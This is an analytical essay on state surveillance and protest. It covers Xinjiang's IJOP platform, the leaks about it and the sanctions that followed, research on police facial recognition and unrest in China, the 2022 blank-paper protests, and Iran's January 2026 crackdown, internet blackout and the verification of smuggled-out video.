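About 11 million Uyghurs live in China, mostly in Xinjiang. In 2009, riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities. The government blamed separatism and religious extremism. In August 2016, it made Chen Quanguo Party secretary of Xinjiang. He built a dense network of street-corner police stations, and the police began using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) during his tenure.

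Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. In early 2018 the organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and a Berlin security company, Cure53, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could read the app's code and rebuild many of its screens, but without a password they couldn't see the central computers or any real person's data.

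The app's code and official documents suggest that the process has five steps:

1. Machines and officials collect data. Cameras recognise faces, checkpoints secretly pick up the identifying codes of people's phones, and petrol stations record who fills which car. Officials visit homes and enter details such as height, blood type and religious practice.
2. The platform links this information to each person's national identity number.
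3. It looks for departures from what the authorities consider normal, such as a phone that has dropped off the network or a trip outside the home district without permission.
4. It sends an officer an "investigative mission" with the person's name, address and supposed problem.
5. The officer questions the person, fills in a form and reports whether the police should investigate further.

If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for instance, the officer can choose an explanation from the form's menu, which includes new appliances, building work, farming, and tools with no reasonable domestic use. If nobody can explain the reading, the officer can mark the person as suspicious.

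Most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious is legal in China. It lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and programs for getting round censorship. It also directs officers to people who have stayed abroad "too long", and to the relatives of anyone who has recently got a new phone number.

The technology may be less advanced than the government claims. Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules, such as sending an officer if the person driving a car isn't its registered owner. Such rules can still do great harm when the police have data on everyone. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in classified Chinese documents, has described the platform as artificial intelligence that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch had better evidence about the app because it had the code, but it couldn't tell whether the central system used more complex methods.

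### What was left for officers to decide

The platform needed many people to run it. Since 2014, the Xinjiang authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch households. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in Chen's first year. One official wrote that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from the work the platform required. This fits Sharp's view that more detailed control needs more helpers.

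However, the IJOP also made it easier to control the helpers. Its app recorded officers' locations when they submitted information and scored how well they completed their tasks. Leniency was dangerous, especially for officials from minorities, because the authorities were also detaining officials they considered disloyal as part of the same campaign. In a 2018 speech, Chen said that "two-faced people" must be broken into pieces. Zenz explains that "two-faced" refers to officials who show leniency or don't always follow orders.

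A police bulletin from June 2017 gives some idea of how often officers let people go. In one week the platform produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists that obtained the bulletin, reports several reasons for the gap. Officers couldn't find some people, others had died while someone else used their identity cards, and some students and officials were "difficult to handle". ICIJ doesn't list cases where an officer investigated someone and found them harmless, though that may have happened too. One week may not be typical, but officers seem to have kept few of the people on the list out of the camps.

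### The China Cables, 2019

The bulletin was one of six documents that ICIJ published with 17 media partners in November 2019 as the China Cables. An anonymous source in Xinjiang had passed on the main ones through Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in exile.

The most important document was a nine-page manual for running the camps, dated November 2017 and approved by Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official. It required staff to double-lock dormitory doors and guard against escapes even during toilet breaks. Detainees had to stay at least a year, though some say they left sooner. Staff scored them on "ideological transformation" and discipline, and the scores helped determine when they could go home.

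Four bulletins dealt with the IJOP. In one, officials ordered local police to screen nearly 2 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, for links to terrorism. Another covered Uyghurs abroad, including 1,535 who had taken foreign citizenship and applied for Chinese visas. The sixth document came from a court that had sentenced a man to ten years in prison for offences that included urging colleagues to pray and to avoid pornography.

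Mulvenon compared the secret papers with other classified Chinese documents and found that they matched the official templates completely. Linguists and other experts also examined the papers. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

Satellite pictures and former detainees had already shown that the camps existed. In October 2018 the regional governor admitted they existed but called them vocational training institutions. In 2019 the embassy still insisted that trainees could go home regularly. The manual made that very hard to believe, because it showed that senior officials had planned the camps as places people couldn't leave. It didn't show how many people were inside or how officials had chosen them.

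### The Xinjiang Police Files, 2022

The next large leak answered some of these questions. According to *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022), someone outside the police hacked the computers of the Konasheher and Tekes county forces, decrypted some of the files and gave them to Zenz. The hacker, who remains anonymous, needed more skill than someone carrying a videotape out of an office, but still worked alone against a very well-equipped police force.

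The leak contained tens of thousands of files, including 5,074 portrait photographs from Konasheher. Zenz used other files to confirm that 2,884 of the people photographed had been detained. The youngest was 15 and the oldest 73. Other pictures showed a man shackled to a chair for questioning and guards pointing rifles during an escape drill. In one speech, Chen told guards to shoot anyone who tried to escape.

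Leaked spreadsheets covered about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher. Zenz calculated that between 12.3% and 12.7% of adults from minorities were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2018, more than 64 times China's official national imprisonment rate. Konasheher is a mainly Uyghur county, so its rate can't be applied to Xinjiang as a whole. ICIJ reported that at least 10,000 county residents had been on IJOP lists for detention or closer checks.

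Zenz recognised that someone might forge documents to discredit research on Xinjiang, perhaps basing them on published findings. He therefore checked identity numbers in the photographs against other files and outside sources, compared the dates and camera serial numbers stored in the images, and matched buildings to satellite pictures. Journalists from 14 news organisations also worked on the material, and DW's *China* (2022) reports that outside experts thought it was probably accurate. Zenz argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material. When the journalists asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the files, a spokesman praised Xinjiang's stability but didn't answer their specific questions.

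### Sanctions, trade and the United Nations

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | United States | Restricted exports to 28 Chinese companies and police bodies, including makers of facial-recognition systems |
| July 2020 | United States | Imposed sanctions on Chen, Zhu and others |
| March 2021 | United States, EU, Britain and Canada | Imposed sanctions on Xinjiang officials together |
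| December 2021 | United States | Passed a ban on goods linked to Uyghur forced labour, in force from June 2022 |
| 31 August 2022 | UN human rights office | Reported possible crimes against humanity |
| 6 October 2022 | UN Human Rights Council | Voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating that report |
| November 2024 | European Union | Adopted a ban on products of forced labour anywhere, to apply from December 2027 |

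The American import ban was the most serious penalty. The law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour, so the importer has to prove that it didn't. The ban was a check because it made the abuse more expensive, though companies can still evade it by sending goods through other countries.

The leaks were only partly responsible for these measures. The first American restrictions came a month before the China Cables, and Congress drew heavily on separate research into factories and cotton picking when it wrote the import law. By the time the Police Files came out in May 2022, nearly all the sanctions were in place. The British and German foreign ministers renewed their criticism, and officials from several countries called for an investigation, according to ICIJ. The files may also have made it harder for the UN human rights office to keep delaying its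 report, which it had been finishing for about a year. The office published the report minutes before the high commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, left her post.

The Council's vote shows how much stronger China's position is than Indonesia's was in 1999, when Indonesia needed foreign loans. China is a major lender and trading partner for much of the Council, and Indonesia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates all voted against a debate. China can also retaliate. It imposed sanctions on Zenz, and in 2026 it barred the New York group Human Rights in China from dealing with Chinese organisations. HRF, a foundation that funds the group's work on AI, says the ban was a response to American measures, including restrictions over Uyghur forced labour.

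### What happened to the camps

On 9 December 2019, two weeks after the China Cables, Xinjiang's governor announced that all the trainees had "graduated". In 2021 Beijing replaced Chen with Ma Xingrui, who promised to keep the hard-line policies. Some camps appear to have closed, but Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. It also cites a May 2026 Financial Times analysis that found Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world.

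The move from camps to prisons had begun long before the leaks, though exposure may have persuaded officials to close the most visible camps sooner. The New York Times reported in August 2019 that Xinjiang's courts had sentenced some 230,000 people in 2017 and 2018. In a June 2018 speech included in the Police Files, Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, described a five-year plan to "stabilise" the region in 2017, consolidate the gains the next year and reach "comprehensive stability" at the end. The government therefore seems to have planned the mass round-ups as a temporary phase, and many of the camps would probably have closed without the leaks.

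The programme that moves rural people into assigned jobs has continued on a huge scale. Xinjiang's plan for 2021 to 2025 projected more than 13.75 million labour transfers, and UN experts think the real number may be higher, according to LatestLY's *UN Experts Accuse China of Systematic Forced Labour Targeting Uyghurs, Tibetans*. The figure counts transfers, so it may include the same person several times. It also doesn't show how many people would have taken the jobs freely, though the experts say nobody can really refuse when doing so may lead to detention. A Chinese spokesman replied that anti-China forces had misled the experts, according to Tibetan Review's *3.36 million Tibetans affected by China’s forced labour drive since 2000* (2026). In November 2026 the charity Anti-Slavery International went further. Its *State-Imposed Forced Labour and Crimes Against Humanity in the Uyghur Region*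 (2026) concludes that the forced labour amounts to enslavement, a crime against humanity.

On this evidence, exposure changed the form of the repression more than its scale. People who went home from the camps were better off, but nobody outside the government knows how many did. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies the region, told ICIJ in 2022 that many people were still missing and might be in prisons or factories.

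The authorities also learned to guard their records. In October 2019, a few months after Zenz used leaked local files in a paper on separated families, Xinjiang ordered officials to move such files to secure or offline systems, taking special care with any that listed people's detention status. This probably made later leaks from Xinjiang less likely, but police elsewhere have been careless. In 2026 The New York Times found an unprotected police database, apparently built for the northern city of Zhangjiakou, with nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and people from Hong Kong and Taiwan. It combined facial recognition with passport, phone and financial details, and included some journalists who had never been to the city.

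### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Researchers can't safely interview people in Xinjiang about whether surveillance keeps them quiet, so the best statistical evidence comes from the rest of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that scans the world's news, with 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of those contracts, 28,023 were public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

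Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Police buy facial recognition where people protest, which makes it hard to find out whether the technology works. A simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which police can't control. They took 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, and noted whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was one of the best predictors. The researchers added up the predictions over three months to estimate how much unrest to expect from the weather alone.

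They then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI) + other factors

"AI" is the stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter, and all variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages. In the basic version, *b* is 0.92 and *c* is −0.23. Where the stock of AI is average, a rise of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, unrest rises by 0.69 (0.92 − 0.23), a quarter less. The reduction is larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues say that AI and cameras together cut the effect of weather by half, though the figures in their table imply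 about 60%. Cameras on their own made no clear difference.

The researchers also tested whether well-run cities might both buy more technology and have fewer protests, but facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. A history of unrest also did not change how a place responded to the weather. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

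Beraja and colleagues also found that after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. They conclude that repression and innovation can support each other, which they call "AI-tocracy".

The evidence on protest is weaker than the evidence on purchasing. In two of the four versions of the main result, the effect of AI is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so police who bought more AI may have differed in some way that the tests missed. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, reports that the researchers admit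 they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

The unrest data are also imperfect because they come from news reports in a heavily censored country, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors usually leave small local protests alone. Fewer than a third of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which in Xinjiang made up almost 40% of police AI purchases, so it provides little evidence about the most heavily policed region. A drop in protests that depend on the weather may not mean that police could prevent a protest over something people cared about deeply. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

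In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they had domestic unrest. There was no similar pattern in AI bought from the United States. The economists didn't test whether the technology then reduced protest in those countries.

### The blank-paper protests

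On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, by the official count. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped residents and blocked fire engines, which officials denied. Residents marched on government offices the next night, and within a day the city promised to lift restrictions in stages.

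Videos of the fire and the march spread on Chinese social media faster than censors could delete them. On 26 November a student in Nanjing stood on the steps of her university with a blank sheet of paper, and others joined her after someone took it away. That night people in Shanghai held a vigil on a street named after Urumqi, and some called on Xi Jinping, the country's leader, to resign. By the end of the weekend there had been protests in more than a dozen cities and on many campuses.

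A blank sheet of paper costs almost nothing, and police found it awkward to arrest someone for holding one because it carried no slogan. Everyone understood what it meant, so it still created common knowledge. It also helped that the complaint was so widely shared, since lockdowns had affected nearly everyone in China, whereas few people outside Xinjiang had experienced the camps.

The videos spread mainly through the Twitter account of Li Ying, a Chinese painter living in Italy. People in China sent him videos, and he posted them, sometimes several a minute. Twitter is blocked in China, but people with software to get round the block could see what was happening in other cities and copy the videos back onto Chinese platforms. Li worked largely alone, with no newsroom to check the clips, but he depended on an American company with a worldwide network that Chinese censors couldn't reach.

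### How police found the protesters

China's surveillance didn't prevent the protests, even in Beijing and Shanghai, which have some of the densest camera networks in the world. It was much more useful for tracing protesters afterwards. The New York Times reported on 2 December that a man in his twenties had gone to the Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles and had changed his jacket in some bushes. The police called him the next day and said they had detected his phone in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived.

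Protesters who spoke to reporters generally thought the police had identified them through their phones, though they couldn't know whether cameras had also helped. The Chinese police could identify many ordinary protesters within a day, whereas the Stasi had known little about most of the Leipzig marchers. The Chinese police questioned people at home, searched phones for foreign apps and filled the protest sites with officers, and there was no second weekend of large protests.

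Human rights groups estimated that police detained more than 100 people. Police in Beijing held a book editor, Cao Zhixin, and three of her friends for about four months. Kamile Wayit, a 19-year-old Uyghur student, reportedly shared a video of the protests while at university in central China. Police arrested her when she went home to Xinjiang, and a court sentenced her to three years for "advocating extremism". In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin to three and a half years for making a documentary about the protests.

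### Did the protests end zero-Covid?

On 7 December the government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. The case for crediting the protesters rests largely on timing. The government had relaxed some rules on 11 November, but several cities tightened theirs again as infections rose, then loosened them after the protests. Guangzhou lifted lockdowns in several districts on 30 November, although it still had thousands of new cases a day. EU officials also said that Xi told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, on 1 December that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of Covid, and that the new variant was less deadly.

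Others think the policy was failing anyway. China reported a record of about 40,000 cases on 27 November, and the virus had reached nearly every province. Local governments were running short of money for testing, and the economy was weak. Mike Ryan, head of emergencies at the World Health Organization, said in mid-December that the virus had been spreading intensively before the government lifted restrictions, because the controls were no longer stopping it.

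If the government had planned to reopen that winter, it would probably have vaccinated more old people first, since only about 40% of those over 80 had received a booster. Either the protests or the spread of the virus could explain why it didn't wait. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* (2023) that the reopening led to about 1.87 million excess deaths in two months.

Zero-Covid would probably have collapsed that winter even without the protests, because the virus was spreading too fast to contain. The protests may have brought the decision forward by a few weeks, and they made it harder for local officials to try another round of lockdowns. Xi could meet the demand to end lockdowns without giving up any power, and the officials who had enforced them were probably tired of them too. He conceded nothing to those who had called for free speech or his resignation.

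## Iran: cassettes in 1978 and satellite-relayed video in 2026

China's police ended the blank-paper protests mostly with phone calls, home visits and arrests. In January 2026 Iran's government cut off the internet, and its security forces shot thousands of people. Iranians still sent out video of the killings, much of it through smuggled satellite terminals, and researchers abroad verified dozens of the clips. The footage didn't stop the shooting, and nine months later the government was still hunting for people who had protested.

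The Iranians who overthrew the monarchy in 1979 used much simpler equipment. They spread an exiled cleric's sermons on cassette tapes, and the monarchy fell when the army declared itself neutral.

### Cassettes and the fall of the Shah

The Shah, Iran's monarch, expelled Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini in 1964 for denouncing his government. Khomeini lived mostly in Najaf, a Shia holy city in Iraq, where followers recorded his sermons. Pilgrims and merchants carried the tapes home, and supporters copied them on ordinary recorders and distributed them through mosques and bazaars. In October 1978 he moved to a village near Paris. From there his aides could send new messages by telephone to supporters in Tehran, who taped and copied them. Cassettes were cheap, and they reached people who couldn't read, who made up more than half of Iranian adults at the time.

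The Shah had about 400,000 troops, a feared secret police force, SAVAK, and control of radio and television, but his police could hardly search every mosque and market stall. *Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994), by Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, argues that cassettes and leaflets were powerful because they travelled through religious networks that people already trusted. The BBC's Persian radio service also reported Khomeini's statements to a national audience.

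In his messages, Khomeini called for strikes, told his followers to win soldiers over and told soldiers to desert. Oil workers went on strike that autumn, which cut off much of the government's income, and more and more soldiers deserted. The Shah fled on 16 January 1979. On 9 February fighting broke out in Tehran between the imperial guard and air force technicians who supported Khomeini, and civilians took up arms to help the technicians. Two days later the commanders declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks, and the government collapsed.

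Without cassettes, the Shah would probably still have fallen, though perhaps later. Leaflets, telephones and foreign radio could have carried many of the same instructions, and the strikers had grievances of their own. The Shah was also ill with cancer and wavered about how much force to use.

Khomeini's government didn't trust the army it had inherited. In 1979 it founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a separate force to protect the revolution, and soon added the Basij, a volunteer militia that the Guards now command. In January 2026 the Guards, the Basij and the police took part in the killings.

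### From the Grand Bazaar to the blackout

The protests began on 28 December 2025 in Tehran's Grand Bazaar, after the currency collapsed, and soon spread to all 31 provinces. Many protesters called for the clerics to give up power. Reuters' *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest* calls the protests the gravest threat to clerical rule in nearly five decades.

President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called for dialogue. But security forces killed at least 28 people in eight provinces between 31 December and 3 January, according to a rights group's count in the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on the Islamic Republic* (2026). On 4 January officers reportedly raided a hospital in the western city of Ilam and beat wounded protesters and medical staff. Pezeshkian ordered an inquiry into the events there,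 and the interior minister assigned it to his own deputy for security and law enforcement. In March the mission was still calling on the government to publish the findings of its investigation into the protests. Iranians could still post video in the first days of the protests, but this evidently did not stop security forces from shooting.

On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet and mobile phones across the country. It needed only to send an order, because internet providers need a state licence and connect to the outside world through state gateways, as The Independent's *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites to stop horror of protest crackdown* explains. The Revolutionary Guards bought a 51% stake in Iran's telecommunications company in 2009, after that year's protests. The government had also shut down the internet before, for a week during protests in 2019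 and again during the Israeli air strikes of June 2025.

The killing became much worse within hours. On 9 January Iran's National Security Council reportedly told the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Internet policy researcher Farzaneh Badiei says in NPR's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* that every time the government has shut down the internet, it has killed many more people than when they could livestream. This doesn't prove that shutdowns cause deaths, because a government is most likely to cut the internet when it already intends to use force. But it suggests that officials want to avoid witnesses, as the Burmese army did when it raided monasteries at night.

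The blackout also changed what protesters knew about one another, with an effect on turnout that is hard to predict. It hid the large crowds in other cities, which should slow a threshold cascade and keep some people at home. But it also hid the shooting, and news of it might have kept even more people at home. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reports that millions went out that night, unaware of the scale of the violence elsewhere. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts the number of protesters in January at only tens of thousands. Both figures are rough because nobody could count the crowds properly during a blackout.

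### How the video got out

Anyone in Iran with a phone could film, but sending the file abroad usually required Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A user needs a dish about the size of a computer monitor, which exchanges signals with one of about 9,500 satellites. The satellite relays the signals to a ground station connected to the internet. The traffic doesn't pass through an Iranian telephone company, so the government can't stop it by cutting a cable.

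Smugglers had been bringing in dishes since 2022 and selling them on the black market. Ahmad Ahmadian runs Holistic Resilience, a group that helps Iranians get round censorship. He told NPR that Iran had about 50,000 dishes, of which about half were in use in mid-January. The Independent mentions estimates above 100,000. If 25,000 were working, there was one for every 3,600 of Iran's 90 million people. That was far too few to replace the ordinary internet, but one dish could send out clips from many phones. Activists said SpaceX had waived its monthly fee, but the company didn't confirm this.

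The government began jamming Starlink on the first evening. The dishes use GPS signals to work out their position and find the satellites, so jamming GPS disrupts the connection. The effect varied by neighbourhood. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, believed Iran didn't have the technology to stop Starlink altogether. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, cites reports that military-grade equipment had disrupted it significantly. Both can be right, because significant disruption can still leave gaps in which someone can send a video.

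Using a dish was dangerous. A law of October 2025 made it a crime to own or use unlicensed satellite internet equipment or to share images with foreign media. Courts could impose the death penalty for the satellite offence if they judged the user to be an "enemy agent", a term the law didn't define. Rights groups said the authorities were tracking down Starlink users during the blackout. Filming in the street was also dangerous. In one clip from Tehran that Amnesty International (2026) analysed, a protester tells the person filming, "Put your phone down. They will shoot your hand."

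Persian-language broadcasters abroad spread the news more widely. BBC Persian and Iran International reach homes in Iran by satellite television, so Iranians without internet access could learn what had happened in other cities. Iran's foreign ministry had labelled both as terrorist organisations in 2022. In July 2025 the intelligence ministry said it had summoned or arrested 98 people inside Iran for links with Iran International.

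The people filming had almost no technology of their own that the state couldn't match, but they used a satellite network that Iran could neither shut down nor fully jam. They could use it only as long as SpaceX let them. Ahmadian said he was always concerned about depending on "the whims of one individual", though he didn't see an immediate problem because the American government supported the protesters.

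### What the footage established

The early footage from January 2026 showed only part of what investigators later established. Human Rights Watch (2026) published its findings on 16 January, eight days into the blackout, after interviewing 21 people and analysing 51 verified photographs and videos. Verified images showed protests in 27 of Iran's 31 provinces, but the organisation's evidence of killings, which came partly from witnesses, covered only eight. In March the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran named nine provinces where security forces had reportedly killed protesters between 8 and 10 January. By September it had found that killings took place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

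The most important videos came from a state forensic centre in Kahrizak, south of Tehran. They show families searching among rows of body bags in a warehouse, in the courtyard and on the pavement outside. The authorities had to let relatives in to identify the dead, and some relatives had phones. A screen showed photographs of the bodies one after another, and in one video its counter reached 250.

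Amnesty International examined five videos from Kahrizak and identified at least 205 body bags, after allowing for bags that appeared in more than one clip. Human Rights Watch counted at least 400 bodies and body bags in three videos posted between 11 and 13 January. The counts may differ because the organisations chose different clips or handled overlaps between clips differently. Human Rights Watch called its figure an undercount because some bodies lay on top of others. All the visible bodies were in civilian clothes, and many still had heart-monitor pads on their chests, so medical staff had probably tried to save them.

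Other clips gave evidence of who was shooting. A six-minute video from the Tehranpars district shows a member of the security forces firing an automatic weapon from the roof of a police station, while others fire at protesters. On 25 January the commander of the police special forces said that police had used no firearms against protesters, only "non-lethal means" such as water cannon and paintball guns. The video makes his statement very hard to believe.

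Some of the footage was unfavourable to the protesters, showing people vandalising a mosque in Tehran and throwing what looked like a petrol bomb into a government building. The government used such incidents to portray the protesters in general as rioters and terrorists. However, the UN mission concluded in its second report that security forces had repeatedly used lethal force against people who posed no imminent threat.

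UN investigators relied heavily on material from outside the official record because Iran wouldn't let them into the country. The government answered 12 of their 44 requests for information and left out the underlying records they had asked for. A UN hiring freeze also made their work harder. For several months they had only about a fifth of their planned staff, and for five months they had no English–Persian interpreter.

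### How many people died

The main independent count comes from the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group that tries to verify each death. The figures below differ in date, in collection method and in whether they include members of the security forces.

| Whose figure | When | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights groups | About 12 January | At least 646 protesters | The Independent |
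| Iranian officials | By 14 January | 2,000 | Amnesty International |
| HRANA | 15 January | More than 2,600 | NPR |
| Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans | 21 January | 3,117 | UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran |
| HRANA | About 28 January | 6,373 | Reuters |
| HRANA | 29 January | 6,479 | WITNESS |
| Medical workers and a health ministry official | Late January | More than 30,000 | WITNESS |
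| An unnamed rights group | By 10 March | More than 7,000 | UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran |

Much of the early increase came from delays in learning about deaths, since most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January. A group that verifies deaths one at a time will also miss people during a blackout. Some families kept quiet because the authorities threatened to bury their relatives in unknown places. A medical worker in Mashhad said officials had buried people before anyone identified them. Some wounded people avoided hospitals because officers were looking for protesters there, and some may have died at home.

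The official count of 3,117 dead has different problems. The government called only 690 of them "rioters" and counted the other 2,427 as members of the security forces or other victims. But officials made some families say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives, or that the dead had belonged to the Basij. Such statements would move people from one official category to another without changing the total, so the breakdown is even less reliable than the total.

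Hospital reports suggest that the total was too low as well. Medical staff at two hospitals in Tehran reported about 500 bodies on 8 January, and a hospital in Kermanshah reportedly received nearly 300 people with no vital signs that day. A hospital in Karaj received 87 bodies on the 8th, and one in Mashhad received about 150 the next night. These reports add up to more than 1,000 bodies at five hospitals in two nights. The accounts mostly reached Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International second-hand and may contain errors, but the mission found killings in every province, and Iran has many more hospitals.

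The evidence for more than 30,000 is much weaker. Health workers and officials could have seen records that HRANA couldn't, but their estimate came without a list of names that outsiders could check. If it is right, the groups checking individual deaths had found fewer than one in four by March. That is possible when families are threatened and communications are restricted. According to *UN* (2026), the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary of the second report, the mission still couldn't give a total in September but had "strong grounds to believe" that the real number was much higher than the government's. About 7,000 deaths is well supported, and the true number could be several times as high.

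### Claims that the videos were fake

WITNESS reports that unnamed Iranian officials called some protest videos, chants and images "AI made". Such claims exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains by calling authentic evidence fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. An official only has to make people doubt a video, not prove it fake, and a blackout helps because viewers can't phone someone who was there.

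Human Rights Watch and GeoConfirmed, a network of volunteers, first matched buildings and streets in the clips to satellite images and other pictures of the same places. They could also compare videos from different people, since a forger would have had to show the same Kahrizak buildings, with the same kinds of bags and vehicles, consistently across several clips. Medical experts then looked at the wounds. The UN mission, for example, recognised the spray pattern of shotgun pellets on several bodies, which matched what doctors and witnesses described.

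Media forensics experts examined disputed files directly for traces of generation or editing. Human Rights Watch asked WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to check a video, reportedly from Mashhad, in which a man in black fires three times from a balcony towards protesters. The experts found no significant signs of AI manipulation. But someone had slowed the video down, perhaps to make the shots easier to see, which made it harder to authenticate, and the experts couldn't rule out other changes. Researchers also couldn't identify the location. The video may well be authentic, but it is weaker evidence than the clips from Kahrizak.

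Verification was also harder than it had been after the Santa Cruz massacre in East Timor. Max Stahl could say publicly where and when he had filmed, and two American reporters could describe the same killings. Most Iranians who filmed in January had to stay anonymous, so researchers had to rely more on the footage itself.

The government undermined its own claims when Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, said on 17 January that "thousands of people" had been killed. The official toll followed four days later. After that, dismissing videos of several hundred bodies as inventions made little sense. The main dispute was then about who had killed them. Pictures of a morgue couldn't settle that, but the video of men firing from the police station was more useful evidence.

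### Why 1979 didn't repeat itself

No large part of the security forces appears to have refused orders or changed sides. The men who fired had more reason to stay loyal than the Shah's conscripts. The Revolutionary Guards exist to defend the Islamic Republic and own businesses that depend on it, so many of their officers could expect to lose their careers, and perhaps their freedom, if it fell. The Shah had already left by February 1979, and his generals could hope to keep some position under the next government. In January 2026, Khamenei was still in charge, and Tehran had no rival government for an officer to join.

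The blackout may also have made defection less likely, because one unit's refusal to fire can start a wider collapse only if other units hear about it. During the worst of the shooting, an officer in Isfahan had little chance of getting reliable news from Tehran through ordinary channels. The Guards had their own communications, so their commanders would have known more than the protesters or the lower ranks.

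Khomeini's tapes brought instructions into Iran from a leader whom many people already followed, while the videos of 2026 mainly carried evidence out. Viewers could learn from the videos that the government had killed people, but not which workers should strike or what a frightened conscript should do. A satellite link can also carry instructions, so this difference came more from the organisation behind the message than from the technology. The mosques had given Khomeini meeting places and trusted messengers throughout the country, but in 2026 the clergy were in power.

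The 1978 protesters also had more time. They marched and went on strike for about a year before the army gave way. In 2026 the government went from its first conciliatory statements to mass killing in less than two weeks, which left little time for strikes or friendly contact with soldiers.

### Arrests and executions

Once the streets were quiet, plain-clothes officers began rounding people up. HRANA had recorded 42,486 arrests by late January, according to Reuters, and another estimate passed 50,000 by mid-February. Activists told Reuters that officers were also detaining people who had joined earlier protests but not these, along with their relatives. Officers also arrested doctors and nurses for treating the wounded. By 17 February the courts had issued more than 8,800 indictments.

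The authorities targeted people who had filmed the protests, among others. Pouriya, a 21-year-old engineering student, spent days in jail for recording protests in his home town. In March investigators summoned him again and accused him of involvement in the killing of a local official. After Zahra, a 23-year-old Iranian studying in Turkey, supported the protesters on Instagram, intelligence officers threatened to arrest her mother. Reuters interviewed more than 75 people, including lawyers and human rights experts, for its October investigation and reported that Iran was going through its fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians said people who might otherwise have protested were now too frightened.

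Foreign pressure may have delayed some executions. In mid-January President Trump said that the killing appeared to be ending and that Iran was calling off executions. If U.S. threats caused a delay, the footage probably contributed by making the killings harder for Trump to ignore. But Iran then executed 29 people in connection with the protests between March and September, and more than 70 others were at risk of a death sentence or execution, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran. Even rushed trials take time, so there might have been few executions before March without foreign pressure.

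### The war and the UN inquiry

On 28 February, seven weeks after the worst killings, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials, but they can't count as a success for people with phones, because two states with far better weapons than Iran's carried them out. The government was still in power in October, after months of attacks.

The footage could have influenced the decision to attack. In late January Trump was considering strikes on leaders and security forces to encourage protesters, sources told Reuters. But he was also demanding limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and American aircraft had already bombed three nuclear sites in June 2025, so war would still have been quite possible without the videos.

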